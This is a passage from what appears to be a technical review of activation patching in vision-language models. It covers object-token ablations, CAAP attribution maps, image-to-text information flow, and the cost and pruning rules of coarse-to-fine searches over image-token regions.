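Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, instead change only the part of the image that the question is about. They use GPT-4o to change the attribute, object or relation in a yes-or-no question, so that "Is the object red?" becomes "Is the object green?" The segmentation model SAM then outlines the matching region, and the image editor PowerPaint repaints it to fit the new wording.

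The edits need checking because they can fail or change something outside the region. Wang and colleagues inspected theirs by hand and discarded about 10% for these reasons. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly for the original image and wrongly for the edited one. This guarantees that there is a correct answer to restore, but it also limits the results to cases where the edit made the model answer wrongly.

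They then used denoising, copying clean activations back into the edited region's tokens after the attention or the MLP part of one layer and measuring how much the logit of the correct answer rose. They sampled 12,647 questions in total and tested LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They infer from patching image and question tokens that both models process the image in layers 0 to 5, relate it to the question in layers 6 to 15, and rely mainly on the question's tokens after that. The models connected objects with the question earlier than they connected attributes and relations.

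This design isolates a property much better than noise does, because the background and the rest of the object stay the same. The measure is less convincing than a logit difference, because it also rises when patching raises "yes" and "no" equally. Results for a region are also easier to interpret in LLaVA-1.5, where each token comes from one square of the grid, than in InstructBLIP, which brings in the image through cross-attention.

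### Choosing the depth

Replacing every image token at the input to LLaVA-1.5's first language-model layer has the same effect as showing the model the other image. Replacing them after the last layer has no effect, because no layer remains to carry the change to the final position. At some depth in between, the model has copied the relevant information into the question's tokens, and replacing the image tokens no longer changes the answer.

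Researchers can look for this depth by patching the whole image at each layer in turn. *Getting to the Point* (2026) does so for three vision-language models fine-tuned to count objects. At each layer, it replaces the original image's activations with those from a different image and measures how often the model still gives its original answer. A high rate at a late layer means only that the patch came too late to change the answer, not that the model ignored the image.

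The same problem affects single regions. Suppose some tokens below the car have picked up its colour by layer 10. Patching the car's tokens at layer 15 leaves those copies in place, so the car may seem unimportant even though the colour came from its tokens. Patching at layer 1 of the language model avoids this, but by then the vision encoder has already mixed information across the tokens.

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) blocked attention between the tokens of an object part, such as an animal's ear, and the rest of the image, instead of patching activations. In models of the LLaVA family, blocking it in both the vision encoder and the language model did far more damage than blocking it in the language model alone. Most of the information about the part was therefore already in its tokens when they left the encoder. When the experimenters weakened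 those tokens, the language model could partly rebuild the missing information from the rest of the image.

After a patch at one layer, the region's tokens can take in information from unpatched tokens at the next layer and recover some of what the patch removed. Overwriting the region's tokens at every layer in a range prevents this, but the result is then the joint effect of the whole range and doesn't show which layer mattered.

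The useful depth for patching varies between models. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations from ordinary images into runs on recoloured ones, they patched the whole sequence at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5, 18 in Qwen2-VL and 19 in InternVL. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) patches single objects in a vision transformer trained to count shapes. In one example, the clean image contained a rectangle and two squares, and the counterfactual run gave a count of two. Copying the activations of both squares' tokens from the clean run restored the count to three, but only at layers 6 to 9.

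An object's tokens at that depth did not hold the total count. With four shapes in the clean image and only the rectangle in the counterfactual one, copying in the activations for the rectangle and any two of the three squares never restored the answer to four. A partial group might have been enough if a single token had held the total. The tests covered only 20 pairs of simple images, but they show why a group that leaves out part of the evidence can have a clear effect and still fail to restore the answer.

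### Causal Attribution via Activation Patching

Izadi and colleagues combine a blank counterfactual, a range of layers and small groups of tokens in a method for image classifiers that they call CAAP. It works on vision transformers with a class token, an extra token that gathers information from the image and from which the model predicts a label. CAAP gives every square of the image a score:

1. Run the classifier on the photograph $x$ and on a white image $x_0$, and save both sets of activations.
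2. For each square $p$, take the set $S(p)$, which contains its token and the eight around it.
3. Build a run in which the tokens in $S(p)$ have the photograph's activations and all other image tokens have the white image's activations, from the first layer to about two thirds of the way through the network. In a classifier with 24 layers, this means the first 16.
4. Let the class token read these activations, and record the score of the label in question.

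In symbols, for every layer $\ell$ in the range:

$$h^{\ell}_{S(p)} \leftarrow h^{\ell}_{S(p)}(x), \qquad h^{\ell}_{\neg S(p)} \leftarrow h^{\ell}_{\neg S(p)}(x_0)$$

This is denoising with a blank counterfactual run. CAAP doesn't subtract the white image's score, but that score is the same for every square, so subtracting it wouldn't change their ranking.

CAAP's activations come from a run in which the whole dog was visible. Pasting the corresponding pixels into a white image, a form of input masking, would give the classifier only a few squares of fur with no dog around them. The surrounding context makes CAAP's activations more informative but also harder to interpret, because a high score shows that a token holds evidence for "dog", and that evidence may have come from pixels elsewhere in the image.

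The limit of two thirds is meant to keep that mixing mostly within the object. Izadi and colleagues found that an object's tokens attend increasingly to one another up to the middle layers, and then attend more to the background. They also tried every range of layers starting from the first, and the maps were best when the range ended at an intermediate layer.

They tested the maps in two ways, each changing the highest-scoring pixels first. The deletion test covers these pixels, so a good map makes the label's score fall quickly. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and sharpens them, so a good map makes the label's score rise quickly. The table shows the insertion result minus the deletion result on ImageNet photographs; higher is better.

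| Classifier | CAAP | Best of nine other methods | Pixels pasted into a white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 | 13.9 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 31.2 |

CAAP scores 8 to 11 points higher than the other methods on three classifiers and 2.5 points lower on DeiT3. The last column uses the same blocks of 3 by 3 squares, so comparing it with CAAP isolates the benefit of patching activations instead of pixels. The figures in that column are the insertion results reported by Izadi and colleagues minus their deletion results. The differences they print are lower, from 10.6 to 22.2, and don't match those separate results. If the separate results are correct, CAAP's advantage over patching pixels is 2 to 17 points, not the 11 to 27 that the printed differences imply.

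They also checked how often the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the object's outline. For CAAP, it did in 73% of images with ViT-L/16, 74% with CLIP and 83% with DeiT3, compared with 53%, 56% and 70% for the next-best method. With DINOv2, the rate was 41% for CAAP and 52% for pasting pixels. DINOv2's register tokens may explain this, because copying one into a white image could bring in evidence for the label. Checking the norms of the highest-scoring tokens would be a simple way to test this.

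Izadi and colleagues compared patching single tokens with patching each token and its neighbours, using a cross of five tokens, a 3 by 3 block and a 5 by 5 block. Single tokens gave the worst maps overall, and every larger group improved the results across the four classifiers. One token often transfers too little evidence for the classifier to recognise anything. Larger groups also blur the map. The 3 by 3 blocks around two adjacent squares share six of their nine tokens, and a single important token can raise the scores of all nine squares whose blocks include it.

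### Scoring every region in one pass

A direct implementation of CAAP needs one forward pass per square. Izadi and colleagues reduce this to one pass for the photograph and one for all the scores, plus a pass for the white image that they can reuse for every photograph. The scoring pass contains a separate class token for each square. An attention mask lets each class token attend to the photograph's activations inside its own block and the white image's activations everywhere else. The class tokens can't attend to one another, so they don't affect one another's scores.

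The trick works only if the image tokens are frozen at their saved values. If the white image's tokens could change in response to the block, they would take different values for each square tested. The model would then have to compute a separate copy of the whole image for every square, which is as much work as running separate passes. With frozen tokens, all the tests share two saved sets of activations and differ only in which activations each class token can attend to.

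The method's pseudocode is inconsistent with its description of the single pass. In the pseudocode, the block's tokens can change again after the last patched layer, but the single pass is described as updating only the class tokens. Updating the block too would require nine extra tokens per square, so the single pass gives identical scores only if the block stays frozen in both versions.

A faster variant also reuses the white image's contribution to attention instead of recalculating it for each class token. This cuts arithmetic operations by about a factor of ten and changes the insertion-minus-deletion results by little more than one point, well within their margin of error.

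Freezing limits a block's score to what the class token reads directly from it, so the test can't detect the block's indirect effects. In ordinary patching, the block could also change other image tokens, which could then influence the answer.

Izadi and colleagues leave multimodal models for future work, but a restricted version of the trick should work for a model such as LLaVA-1.5. Its image tokens come before the question and don't depend on it, so an experimenter could freeze them at their values from the clean and counterfactual runs. The question's tokens couldn't be frozen, because the answer forms there, so each region would need its own copy of the question instead of a single class token. For 64 regions and a 20-token question, the model would process 1,280 extra tokens per layer, compared with 38,144 (64 × 596) for separate passes over the image and the question.

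The scores would differ from those of ordinary patching, in which the model recomputes the image tokens after the region, and these can pass the change on to the question. Including that route requires a new copy of all the later image tokens for every region. For a region near the top of the image, that is almost the whole grid, so most of the saving disappears. A reasonable compromise is to score all the regions with the later image tokens frozen, then retest some of them with ordinary patching, including some with low scores, to see how much the frozen version misses.

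## Results from patching objects and whole images

Ablating an object's tokens often stops a vision-language model from naming the object, while ablating the same number of random tokens has very little effect. Researchers have found this pattern in several LLaVA and InternVL models, on photographs and video. Replacing the activations of the whole image gives more varied results, because for some questions the relevant information has already moved into the text tokens by the middle layers. All the experiments in this section change the models' internal activations. Researchers also edited pixels in some of them, but only to choose suitable images or create a counterfactual run.

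### Removing an object's tokens

Neo and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and the related LLaVA-Phi on COCO photographs with fewer than four annotated objects. They replaced the target object's tokens with an average token just before the tokens entered the language model. They then asked the model to describe the image, checking whether it still named the object, and separately asked whether the object was present. For 100 hand-picked photographs, they also asked an open question such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the share of LLaVA-1.5's initially correct answers that became wrong.

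| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and one ring of neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two rings | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Highest gradients | 10 | 21% | 3% | 7% |
| Highest gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

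The drop of more than 70% that the paper highlights occurs only when the ring of neighbouring tokens is patched along with the object. Patching the object's own tokens alone produced less than half that drop in every test. The number of tokens doesn't explain the difference, since patching 40 random tokens had almost no effect. The ring probably matters because the vision encoder has carried some of the object's information into it.

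Ablating register tokens had little effect, which is evidence against the idea that LLaVA-1.5 names objects mainly from a global summary stored in the background. The evidence is weak because the test ablated only about three tokens per image. In one photograph of apples, some background tokens seemed to hold a count of the fruit, but ablating them didn't change the model's description.

The yes-or-no question gave the smallest effects in LLaVA-1.5. One likely reason is that models answer "yes" too readily. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues erased objects from photographs and asked three models about those objects, the models still answered "yes" in 56 to 70% of cases.

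The LLaVA-1.5 figures probably also come from few images. Although 4,318 photographs passed the filters, every percentage for descriptions and yes-or-no questions matches a whole number of images out of 39, or out of 41 for the random tokens. If those are the sample sizes, the gap between 51% and 36% on the yes-or-no question amounts to six images. By the same arithmetic, LLaVA-Phi's yes-or-no results appear to come from 488 images, which would make them more reliable. In that model, removing the object and one ring changed 86% of answers, compared with 27% for 40 high-gradient tokens and none for 40 random ones.

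### Naming an object and locating it

Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger objects and two tasks, using 2,248 objects in 1,720 COCO photographs. The model had to list every object in the image for the naming task and give the coordinates of a box around the target for the locating task. They scored each box by its overlap with the correct one (the shared area divided by the combined area) and averaged the success rates at overlap thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the percentage of successes.

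| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B: name | locate | LLaVA-1.5 13B: name | locate | InternVL3.5 8B: name | locate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 | 65 | 47 | 83 | 73 |
| Object | 19 | 6 | 31 | 7 | 33 | 11 |
| Object's interior only | 55 | 32 | 65 | 44 | 82 | 72 |
| Highest gradients | 44 | 16 | 49 | 13 | 71 | 16 |
| Random | 57 | 35 | 64 | 45 | 83 | 70 |

The control groups were the same size as the object in the LLaVA models and slightly larger in InternVL, at 16% of all tokens.

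In the first row, the smaller LLaVA listed only 58% of the objects before any ablation, even though the filter should have kept only objects that all three models could find. The filter may have used a different prompt, such as the yes-or-no question. The groups can still be compared, because every row uses the same objects.

Removing the object cut the locating score by 83 to 85% of its original value, but the naming score by only 52 to 67%. Some of the remaining successes came from the surroundings. Also removing one ring of neighbours around the object lowered naming to between 11 and 24% and locating to below 4%.

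Removing an object's tokens and removing high-gradient tokens have more similar effects on locating than on naming. In InternVL, ablating high-gradient tokens reduced the locating score to 16%, close to the 11% for the object's own tokens, but left the naming score at 71%. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found a similar pattern on Pascal VOC, another collection of annotated photographs. InternVL's locating score there fell to 26% without the object tokens and to 27% without the same number of high-gradient tokens, while its naming score fell to 53% and 89%, respectively. An object mask is therefore a good guide to the tokens InternVL needs to name an object, but it is little better than a gradient ranking at finding the tokens needed to locate it.

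Removing only the interior, by shrinking the mask by one token on every side, had little effect on either task. High-gradient groups of about the same size lowered the locating score much more, from 47% to 24% in the larger LLaVA and from 73% to 44% in InternVL, so the interior's small size doesn't fully explain its weak effect.

The interior result has two possible explanations. The tokens at the object's edge may hold most of the evidence, or the edge and the interior may hold the same evidence, so that either is enough. Ablating the edge while leaving the interior intact would help distinguish these explanations, because the model should fail under the first and still succeed under the second.

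### Do tokens mark an object's extent?

Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose that a model determines an object's bounding box from the set of positions that hold object-related tokens, and that how the tokens are arranged within this "container" matters little. They tested this by shuffling and copying tokens at the input to the language model. These interventions are more specific than ablation because they keep the object's information in the sequence and change only where it is.

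Shuffling the tokens within the object mask barely affected how well the LLaVA models located objects. The score stayed at 35% in the 7B model and fell from 47% to 45% in the 13B model. Shuffling all the image tokens reduced the scores to 2% or less. This fits the proposal well, since only the second shuffle destroys the object's outline.

InternVL fits this pattern much less well. Shuffling the object's tokens cut its locating score from 73% to 38%, although the paper describes the effect as slight. The arrangement of tokens within the object clearly matters in this model. Part of the drop might have a technical cause, because the object appears in both the thumbnail and the tiles, and moving tokens between them would mix different scales.

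Object naming hardly depended on position. Shuffling the entire image slightly increased the number of objects the LLaVA models named and lowered InternVL's score only from 83% to 81%. The models could list objects as long as the right tokens were somewhere in the sequence. Ablating a region can therefore measure what its tokens contain without showing that the model uses their location.

In the enlarging test, Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied random tokens from the object into the positions around it, so a token from a face's eye might end up below its mouth. They added one or two rings of copies, repeated the random choice ten times, and compared the predicted boxes with the correct box enlarged by different amounts. In all three models, the predicted boxes best matched the correct box enlarged by one token on each side when one ring was added, and by two tokens when two rings were added.

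This is the best evidence for the container idea, which predicts the direction and size of the change here but predicts only a failure under ablation. Together, the tests support the claim in all three models that object tokens mark the object's extent. They support the stronger claim, that the order of tokens inside the object doesn't matter, only in LLaVA-1.5.

### Objects in video

In *CIRCUITPROBE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the object test to video. They used 7B versions of LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, with an image-trained and a video-trained variant of each. The clips came from STAR, a benchmark of questions about everyday actions. The researchers kept questions that the model answered correctly on the original clip but incorrectly when they masked the important object.

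They selected the tokens whose squares lay entirely inside the object's bounding box. This excludes tokens that cross the edge of the box but can include background in its corners. As in the image studies, they replaced these tokens with an average token. The table shows accuracy on open questions as a percentage of the accuracy without ablation.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | LLaVA-NeXT, image | LLaVA-NeXT, video | OneVision, image | OneVision, video |
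|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 354 | 18.1 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 60.8 |
| Object and two rings | 634 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 30.9 | 51.7 |
| Register tokens | 13 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 84.7 | 90.3 |
| Random | 100 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| Random | 900 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 85.3 | 90.4 |

In every model, the object's tokens mattered far more than 900 random ones, and the effect was much larger in LLaVA-NeXT than in OneVision. The image-trained OneVision lost about 15% of its accuracy with every control group, from 13 register tokens to 900 random ones. Because this loss didn't grow with the number of tokens, it is unlikely to reflect what they contain. It may come from unstable answers or from how the experiment inserts the average token. The object's specific effect in that model is therefore probably nearer 45 points than 60.

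Zhang and colleagues then replaced the object's tokens with the embedding of its name, such as the vector the language model would receive for the word "towel". This raised accuracy on open questions in the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT from 17.3% under ablation to 82.9%. An incorrect name lowered accuracy. They conclude that reasoning depends on representations aligned with language.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Many of the questions ask which object a person handled, so the inserted word is often the answer itself. The recovery shows that the language model can read a word placed among the image tokens, but not that it had turned the original tokens into something like that word.

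### How long the object's tokens matter

The object ablations above all act at the input to the language model, so they don't show when the model uses the tokens. Li and colleagues investigated this by denoising. They chose 500 COCO photographs, asked about an object present in each, and created the counterfactual run by adding Gaussian noise to the whole photograph. They then restored one component at one layer for one of seven categories of token. The components were the attention output, the MLP output, and the hidden state, which is the token's full activation at that layer. They measured the share of the lost probability of "yes" that each restoration recovered.

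In both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, the hidden states of image tokens had their main effect in layers 0 to 10, and the last token's hidden state mattered in layers 18 to 31. Between these two ranges, the last token's attention output had a strong effect, and its attention to the object's image tokens and to the object's name in the question rose sharply around layer 15. The MLP effects shifted similarly, from the object's image tokens in early layers to its name in middle layers and the last token in later layers.

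The late effect at the last token is partly inevitable. At the final layer, the answer depends only on that token, so restoring its hidden state has to restore the answer. The early effect at the image tokens is more informative. However, because every object was present, a patch that makes the model more inclined to answer "yes" to anything would also count as recovery. Questions about absent objects would help rule this out.

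Schaumlöffel and colleagues located the transfer by blocking attention instead of replacing activations. They prevented all tokens after the image from attending to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. Performance dropped most when they blocked attention in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and the middle to late layers of InternVL, which is further evidence that the useful depth for patching varies between models.

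In LLaVA-1.5, Neo and colleagues blocked only the last token's attention to the object's tokens and one ring of neighbouring tokens. When they did this in layers 15 to 24, 82% of the correct answers stayed correct, and when they did it in every layer, 67% did. Yet ablating the same group of tokens had left only 13% of the open questions correct. Much of the object's information must therefore reach the answer through other tokens.

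Those other tokens are more likely to be the question's own than the last row of the image, which Basu and colleagues had suggested might hold a summary. When Neo and colleagues stopped the last row from attending to the rest of the image, accuracy didn't change.

### Replacing every image token

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared patching all of an image's tokens, the largest possible group, with patching the text tokens. They used 100 images of recoloured objects per model and counted a flip when the answer changed from the visible colour to the object's usual one.

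They chose the layer using the logit lens, which converts the last token's activation at each layer into scores for possible answers. The crossover is the first layer at which the visible colour reliably scores higher than the usual one. The table is sorted by average crossover depth, as a percentage of the model's layers. The last column is the flips from image tokens alone divided by the flips from all positions.

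| Model | Crossover depth | Flips: all positions | Image tokens only | Text tokens only | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro 7B | 36% | 82 | 83 | 0 | 101% |
| InternVL2 26B | 37% | 72 | 72 | 2 | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 40% | 60 | 58 | 0 | 97% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 42% | 78 | 77 | 1 | 99% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 52% | 73 | 73 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 57% | 84 | 84 | 0 | 100% |
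| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 60% | 68 | 67 | 0 | 99% |
| InternVL2 8B | 66% | 63 | 51 | 1 | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71% | 82 | 57 | 0 | 70% |

Patching the last token alone had almost no effect, because at the layers tested the colour was still mostly in the image tokens.

In the smaller Qwen2-VL, replacing the text tokens alone gave no flips, but replacing all positions gave 25 more flips than replacing the image tokens alone. The most likely explanation is that some of the colour information was in both the image and text tokens, so patching only one set left that information in the other. The finding that text tokens contribute nothing therefore applies only when the image tokens are intact.

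Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the lower figures for the smaller Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 to their architecture, and note that the difference disappears in the larger versions. Patch depth is another possible cause. The two models with the lowest retention also have the latest crossovers, so more colour information may have left the image tokens before the patch, whereas the larger versions cross over earlier. Patching all the models at the same relative depths would show whether size or depth matters more.

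Every flip is also to the usual colour, which is what a model would guess if the patch erased the visible colour. They count the absence of flips in the other direction as support for their causal claim, but it follows largely from the design, because all the inserted activations came from ordinary images. A better test would be to copy activations from a red banana into the run on the blue one. If the answer became "red", the patch must have carried colour information.

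### When the information moves to the text

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) asked whether this pattern depends on the task. They compared a direct route, in which visual information passes from the image tokens to the last token, with a text-mediated route, in which it passes through the question's tokens first. Their main experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B on three kinds of question: naming an object, locating one object relative to another, and locating an object in the image.

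Each pair of images had the same question but different answers. In simple drawings of coloured shapes, only the relevant property changed. For questions about position and relations in photographs, the second image was a mirror image of the first, so that left became right. One test replaced the question's tokens at every layer with those from the run on the other image and left the image tokens unchanged, so the image and text tokens supported different answers. The table shows how often the model's answer followed the text tokens.

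| Question | Drawings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of an object | 0% | 3% |
| Relation between two objects | 98% | 91% |
| Position in the image | 0% | 90% |

Patching one layer at a time gave the same division. For naming, replacing the image tokens changed the answer through most of the network, and replacing the text tokens had no effect at any layer. For spatial relations, replacing the image tokens changed the answer in early layers, but the effect moved to the text tokens at intermediate depth, and after that replacing every image token had no effect. Salazar and colleagues report the same main patterns in LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and larger versions of Qwen3-VL.

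The colour results fit this account, because reading a colour is more like naming an object than comparing two positions. But the evidence for naming in photographs is more limited than the rest, since it comes from 61 pairs and most of the questions in that dataset are about what a person is holding.

The difference between drawings and photographs is harder to interpret. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a crowded photograph the model must first identify which object the question refers to. But the counterfactuals also differ, since only one shape is moved in a drawing, while mirroring a photograph moves everything. Moving a single object in a photograph would be a fairer comparison.

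When the prompt listed the possible answers, patching the text tokens began to affect naming in the middle layers. Listing the answers didn't change the main route in the other tasks, and paraphrasing the question didn't change it in any task tested. A result for one prompt format may therefore not apply to another, even with the same image and correct answer.

A model may also be able to use routes that it doesn't normally use. Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and inserted the text tokens' activations from the run on the original image. The model still named 82% of the objects in photographs and all of the shapes in drawings. So the text tokens held enough information to name the object, even though they hadn't changed the answer when the image tokens supported a different one.

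Blocking attention gave further evidence of a backup route. Preventing the last token from attending to the image changed accuracy by no more than 4 percentage points in any task. Preventing the question's tokens from attending to the image cut accuracy on photographs by 35 points for relations and 18 for positions, but by only 3 for naming. Preventing the last token from attending to the question also had little effect. One possible reason is that Salazar and colleagues did not block the special tokens that mark the parts of the prompt, so these may have carried the visual information instead.

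They argue that ablation and blocked attention show what a model can do without a component, whereas patching between paired images shows what the model uses. The distinction is valuable, but their paired test creates a state that never occurs in an ordinary run, in which image and text tokens support different answers. The test therefore shows which source determines the answer when the two conflict. When they agree, the weaker source may still add to the model's confidence. Their score also counts negative values as zero, so it would miss some harmful effects.

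### What this means for a search over regions

The results justify searching for compact regions in tasks that depend on a particular object. In several models and datasets, the object's tokens mattered more for naming it than the same number of random or high-gradient tokens. The evidence is weaker for other tasks, because most of the objects tested were ones the models had to see to answer correctly. The experiments give little guidance on questions about a whole scene, such as whether a room looks tidy.

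The input to the language model is a good place to patch when searching for the part of the image that supplied the evidence, because a region's effect there includes both routes. A search at a later layer can miss the text-mediated route.

Suppose a researcher asks Qwen3-VL whether a cup is to the left of a plate and patches 64 blocks of image tokens at a late layer. Every block may have an effect near zero, even those that show the cup and the plate, because the question's tokens already encode the answer. Splitting the blocks further would take more compute and give the same null result.

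Three preliminary passes per layer can reveal this problem. One replaces all the image tokens, another replaces all the tokens after the image, including the special tokens, and the third replaces both groups. In a model with 28 layers, this takes 84 passes, about 2% of the 4,096 needed to test every token of a large image at a single layer. If the image tokens have no effect at a layer but the later tokens do, a search over regions should start at an earlier layer. If replacing both groups has a much larger effect than expected from replacing each separately, as in the smaller Qwen2-VL, the later tokens probably hold a copy of the image information. The search then needs to replace the later tokens along with each region, or start before the model makes the copy.

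## Binary and quadtree search for the tokens that matter

Once the preliminary passes have identified a layer at which the image tokens still affect the answer, the next step is to find which tokens matter. A coarse-to-fine search patches large regions, drops those with little effect, divides the others and repeats. If the tokens that matter lie in a few compact regions, this takes dozens of passes instead of thousands. Much of the evidence for such searches comes from masking pixels in image classifiers or patching components of text-only language models. For image tokens in a vision-language model, the size of the grid is enough to calculate how many passes a search needs, but not how often it finds the right tokens.

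### The search step by step

The researcher saves the counterfactual activations at the chosen layer and divides the token grid into a few large blocks. The search patches each block separately and measures its group effect. A pruning rule then decides which blocks to split. The search tests the parts of those blocks in the same way, and continues until it reaches single tokens, has no regions left to split or uses up its budget. With noising, a fixed threshold and splits into quarters, the procedure is:

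```
baseline ← m(clean run)
regions  ← the starting blocks
while regions is not empty and passes remain:
    for each S in regions:
        E(S) ← m(clean run with S patched) − baseline
    passed  ← every S in regions with |E(S)| > threshold
    regions ← the quarters of every S in passed with more than one token
return every region that passed but has no quarter that passed
```

The last line covers regions that have an effect as a whole although none of their quarters does alone. This can happen when two quarters hold the same evidence. The search should then return the whole region, which a search that reported only single tokens would miss.

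Suppose a photograph gives a grid of 64 by 64 tokens, and the model has to read a small sign in rows 20 and 21, columns 37 and 38, counting from 0. The search starts with 16 blocks of 16 by 16 tokens, and only the block containing the sign passes the test. One of its 8-by-8 quarters passes, then one 4-by-4 quarter of that. The sign straddles two of the next 2-by-2 quarters, so both pass, and testing their eight tokens one at a time finds the four that show the sign. Splitting five regions into four parts each takes 20 forward passes. With the 16 starting blocks and the clean run, the total is 37.

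### What the search costs

On this grid, four rounds of splitting lead from blocks 16 tokens wide to single tokens. The clean run and the starting blocks take 17 passes, and every split adds four. If the search splits at most $k$ regions in each round, the number of passes is

$$N \le 17 + 4 \times 4k = 17 + 16k$$

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) derives the general bound for a search that masks pixels in image classifiers, which is $17 + 4k\ell$ passes for $\ell$ rounds. With $k = 3$ and $\ell = 4$, the search takes at most 65 passes, while a full sweep takes 4,097. Activation patching adds one pass to each figure for the counterfactual run.

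Sweeping a fixed grid of 64 blocks, each eight tokens wide, also takes 65 passes. The search covers most of the image more coarsely than this grid does, but it reaches single tokens in up to three places.

In the worst case, every region passes the test, and the search tests 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 regions. With the clean run, that is 5,457 forward passes, a third more than the sweep. The search breaks even at 1,020 of a possible 1,360 splits, so many splits can be wasted before it becomes slower than the sweep.

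The number of splits depends on both how many tokens matter and where they are. The table assumes that 64 tokens matter and that a region passes whenever it contains at least one of them.

| Position of the 64 tokens | Regions split | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of 8 by 8, aligned with the blocks | 22 | 105 |
| The same square, moved by one row and one column | 39 | 173 |
| One token in each 8 by 8 block of the image | 208 | 849 |

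The search needs eight times as many passes for scattered evidence as for the aligned square, but that would still be only about a fifth of the passes in a full sweep. A more serious problem with scattered evidence is that each block contains only one important token among many others, so that token's effect is easier to miss.

Starting with smaller blocks reduces the risk of missing something in the first round, for a modest number of extra passes. With $k = 3$, starting with 64 blocks instead of 16 raises the limit from 65 passes to 101, but it skips the round that prunes the largest blocks, which hold 256 tokens each. Starting with the whole image offers no such protection and saves no passes, since the limit is then 66.

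The search saves more passes at higher image resolutions. Doubling the width and height of the grid quadruples the number of passes in a sweep but adds only one round to the search, or at most $4k$ passes. LLaVA-1.5's small grid of 24 by 24 tokens divides into 16 blocks of 6 by 6, which divide into blocks of 3 by 3 and then into single tokens. A search that splits three blocks per round takes 56 passes, compared with 577 for a sweep.

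These figures are for one layer and one pair of images. An object occupies different tokens in different photographs, so the search usually has to start over for each pair. With $k = 3$, 100 pairs would take up to 6,500 passes at one layer, compared with 409,700 for full sweeps.

### Halving or quartering

A binary search splits regions in half, usually across their longer side, so it needs two rounds to divide a region into quarters, which a quadtree search does in one. If a region has passed and only one of its quarters matters, both searches take four more tests. The binary search tests the two halves, then the two parts of the half that passes. If important quarters lie in both halves, the binary search takes six tests and the quadtree search still takes four. The binary search needs fewer tests only if neither half passes, because it then stops after two.

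Quartering also needs fewer rounds. From 16 blocks, it reaches single tokens after five rounds of tests, while halving takes nine. A graphics processor can run the tests within a round as a batch because they don't depend on one another, but the next round has to wait for their results. Halving, however, adapts better to irregular regions. A tree that follows image content, as in the work of Rashid and colleagues, already divides regions in two.

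If effects were exactly additive, halving would need to test only one half of each region, because the other half's effect would equal the whole region's effect minus the tested half's. Finding one important token among 4,096 would then take 12 tests after the first instead of 24. Testing both halves is still worthwhile because it reveals any interaction between them. Quartering allows the same check at every split without extra passes, provided the search keeps its earlier measurements.

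### Choosing a pruning rule

A pruning rule has to settle two things: how large an effect must be, and whether its sign matters. Suppose noising changes the logit difference by −2.0 in block A, −0.6 in B, −0.3 in C and +0.7 in D, and by less than 0.05 in every other block. A fixed threshold of 0.25 and a relative threshold of one quarter of the largest effect, here 0.5, select different blocks:

| Effects considered | Fixed threshold | Relative threshold |
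|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative | A, B, C, D | A, B, D |
| Negative only | A, B, C | A, B |

A fixed threshold has the same meaning in every round and on every image, and it allows the search to return nothing if no region matters. However, smaller regions usually have smaller effects. If each of the 256 tokens in a block contributes −0.01, the block has an effect of −2.56, its quarters −0.64 each, and their quarters −0.16 each. A threshold of 0.25 in magnitude would stop the search at regions eight tokens wide. Stopping there is sensible because no smaller part stands out, but the same threshold could also discard a single token that matters more than its neighbours.

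A relative threshold adjusts to the size of the effects in each round. Danese and colleagues use one for most images and note that the region with the largest effect always passes unless all effects are zero. A purely relative rule therefore keeps splitting regions even when the only effects are numerical noise. It may also discard a region with a real but modest effect because another region's effect is very large, as happens to block C.

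*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) offers both kinds of threshold for masking inputs to image classifiers. The relative threshold compares regions in the same round and can, for example, keep those above the median. On the 64 by 64 grid, keeping half the regions in each round would take 497 passes for every image. The number of passes is therefore predictable, but a photograph with one small important object takes as many as one with evidence everywhere.

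A good compromise is to split only the regions whose effects pass a low fixed threshold and, if too many pass, to start with the largest effects. The researcher can set the threshold by patching control regions that should have no effect, such as background that is the same in both images. The control regions need to be the same size as the regions tested in each round.

The threshold should be low because wrongly discarding a region removes everything in it from the search, whereas wrongly keeping one adds four passes and the next round will probably reveal the mistake. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, make the same point about experiments that screen many inputs for the important ones. Practitioners often care more about detecting every important input than about avoiding false alarms, because nobody investigates an input that the screening has missed.

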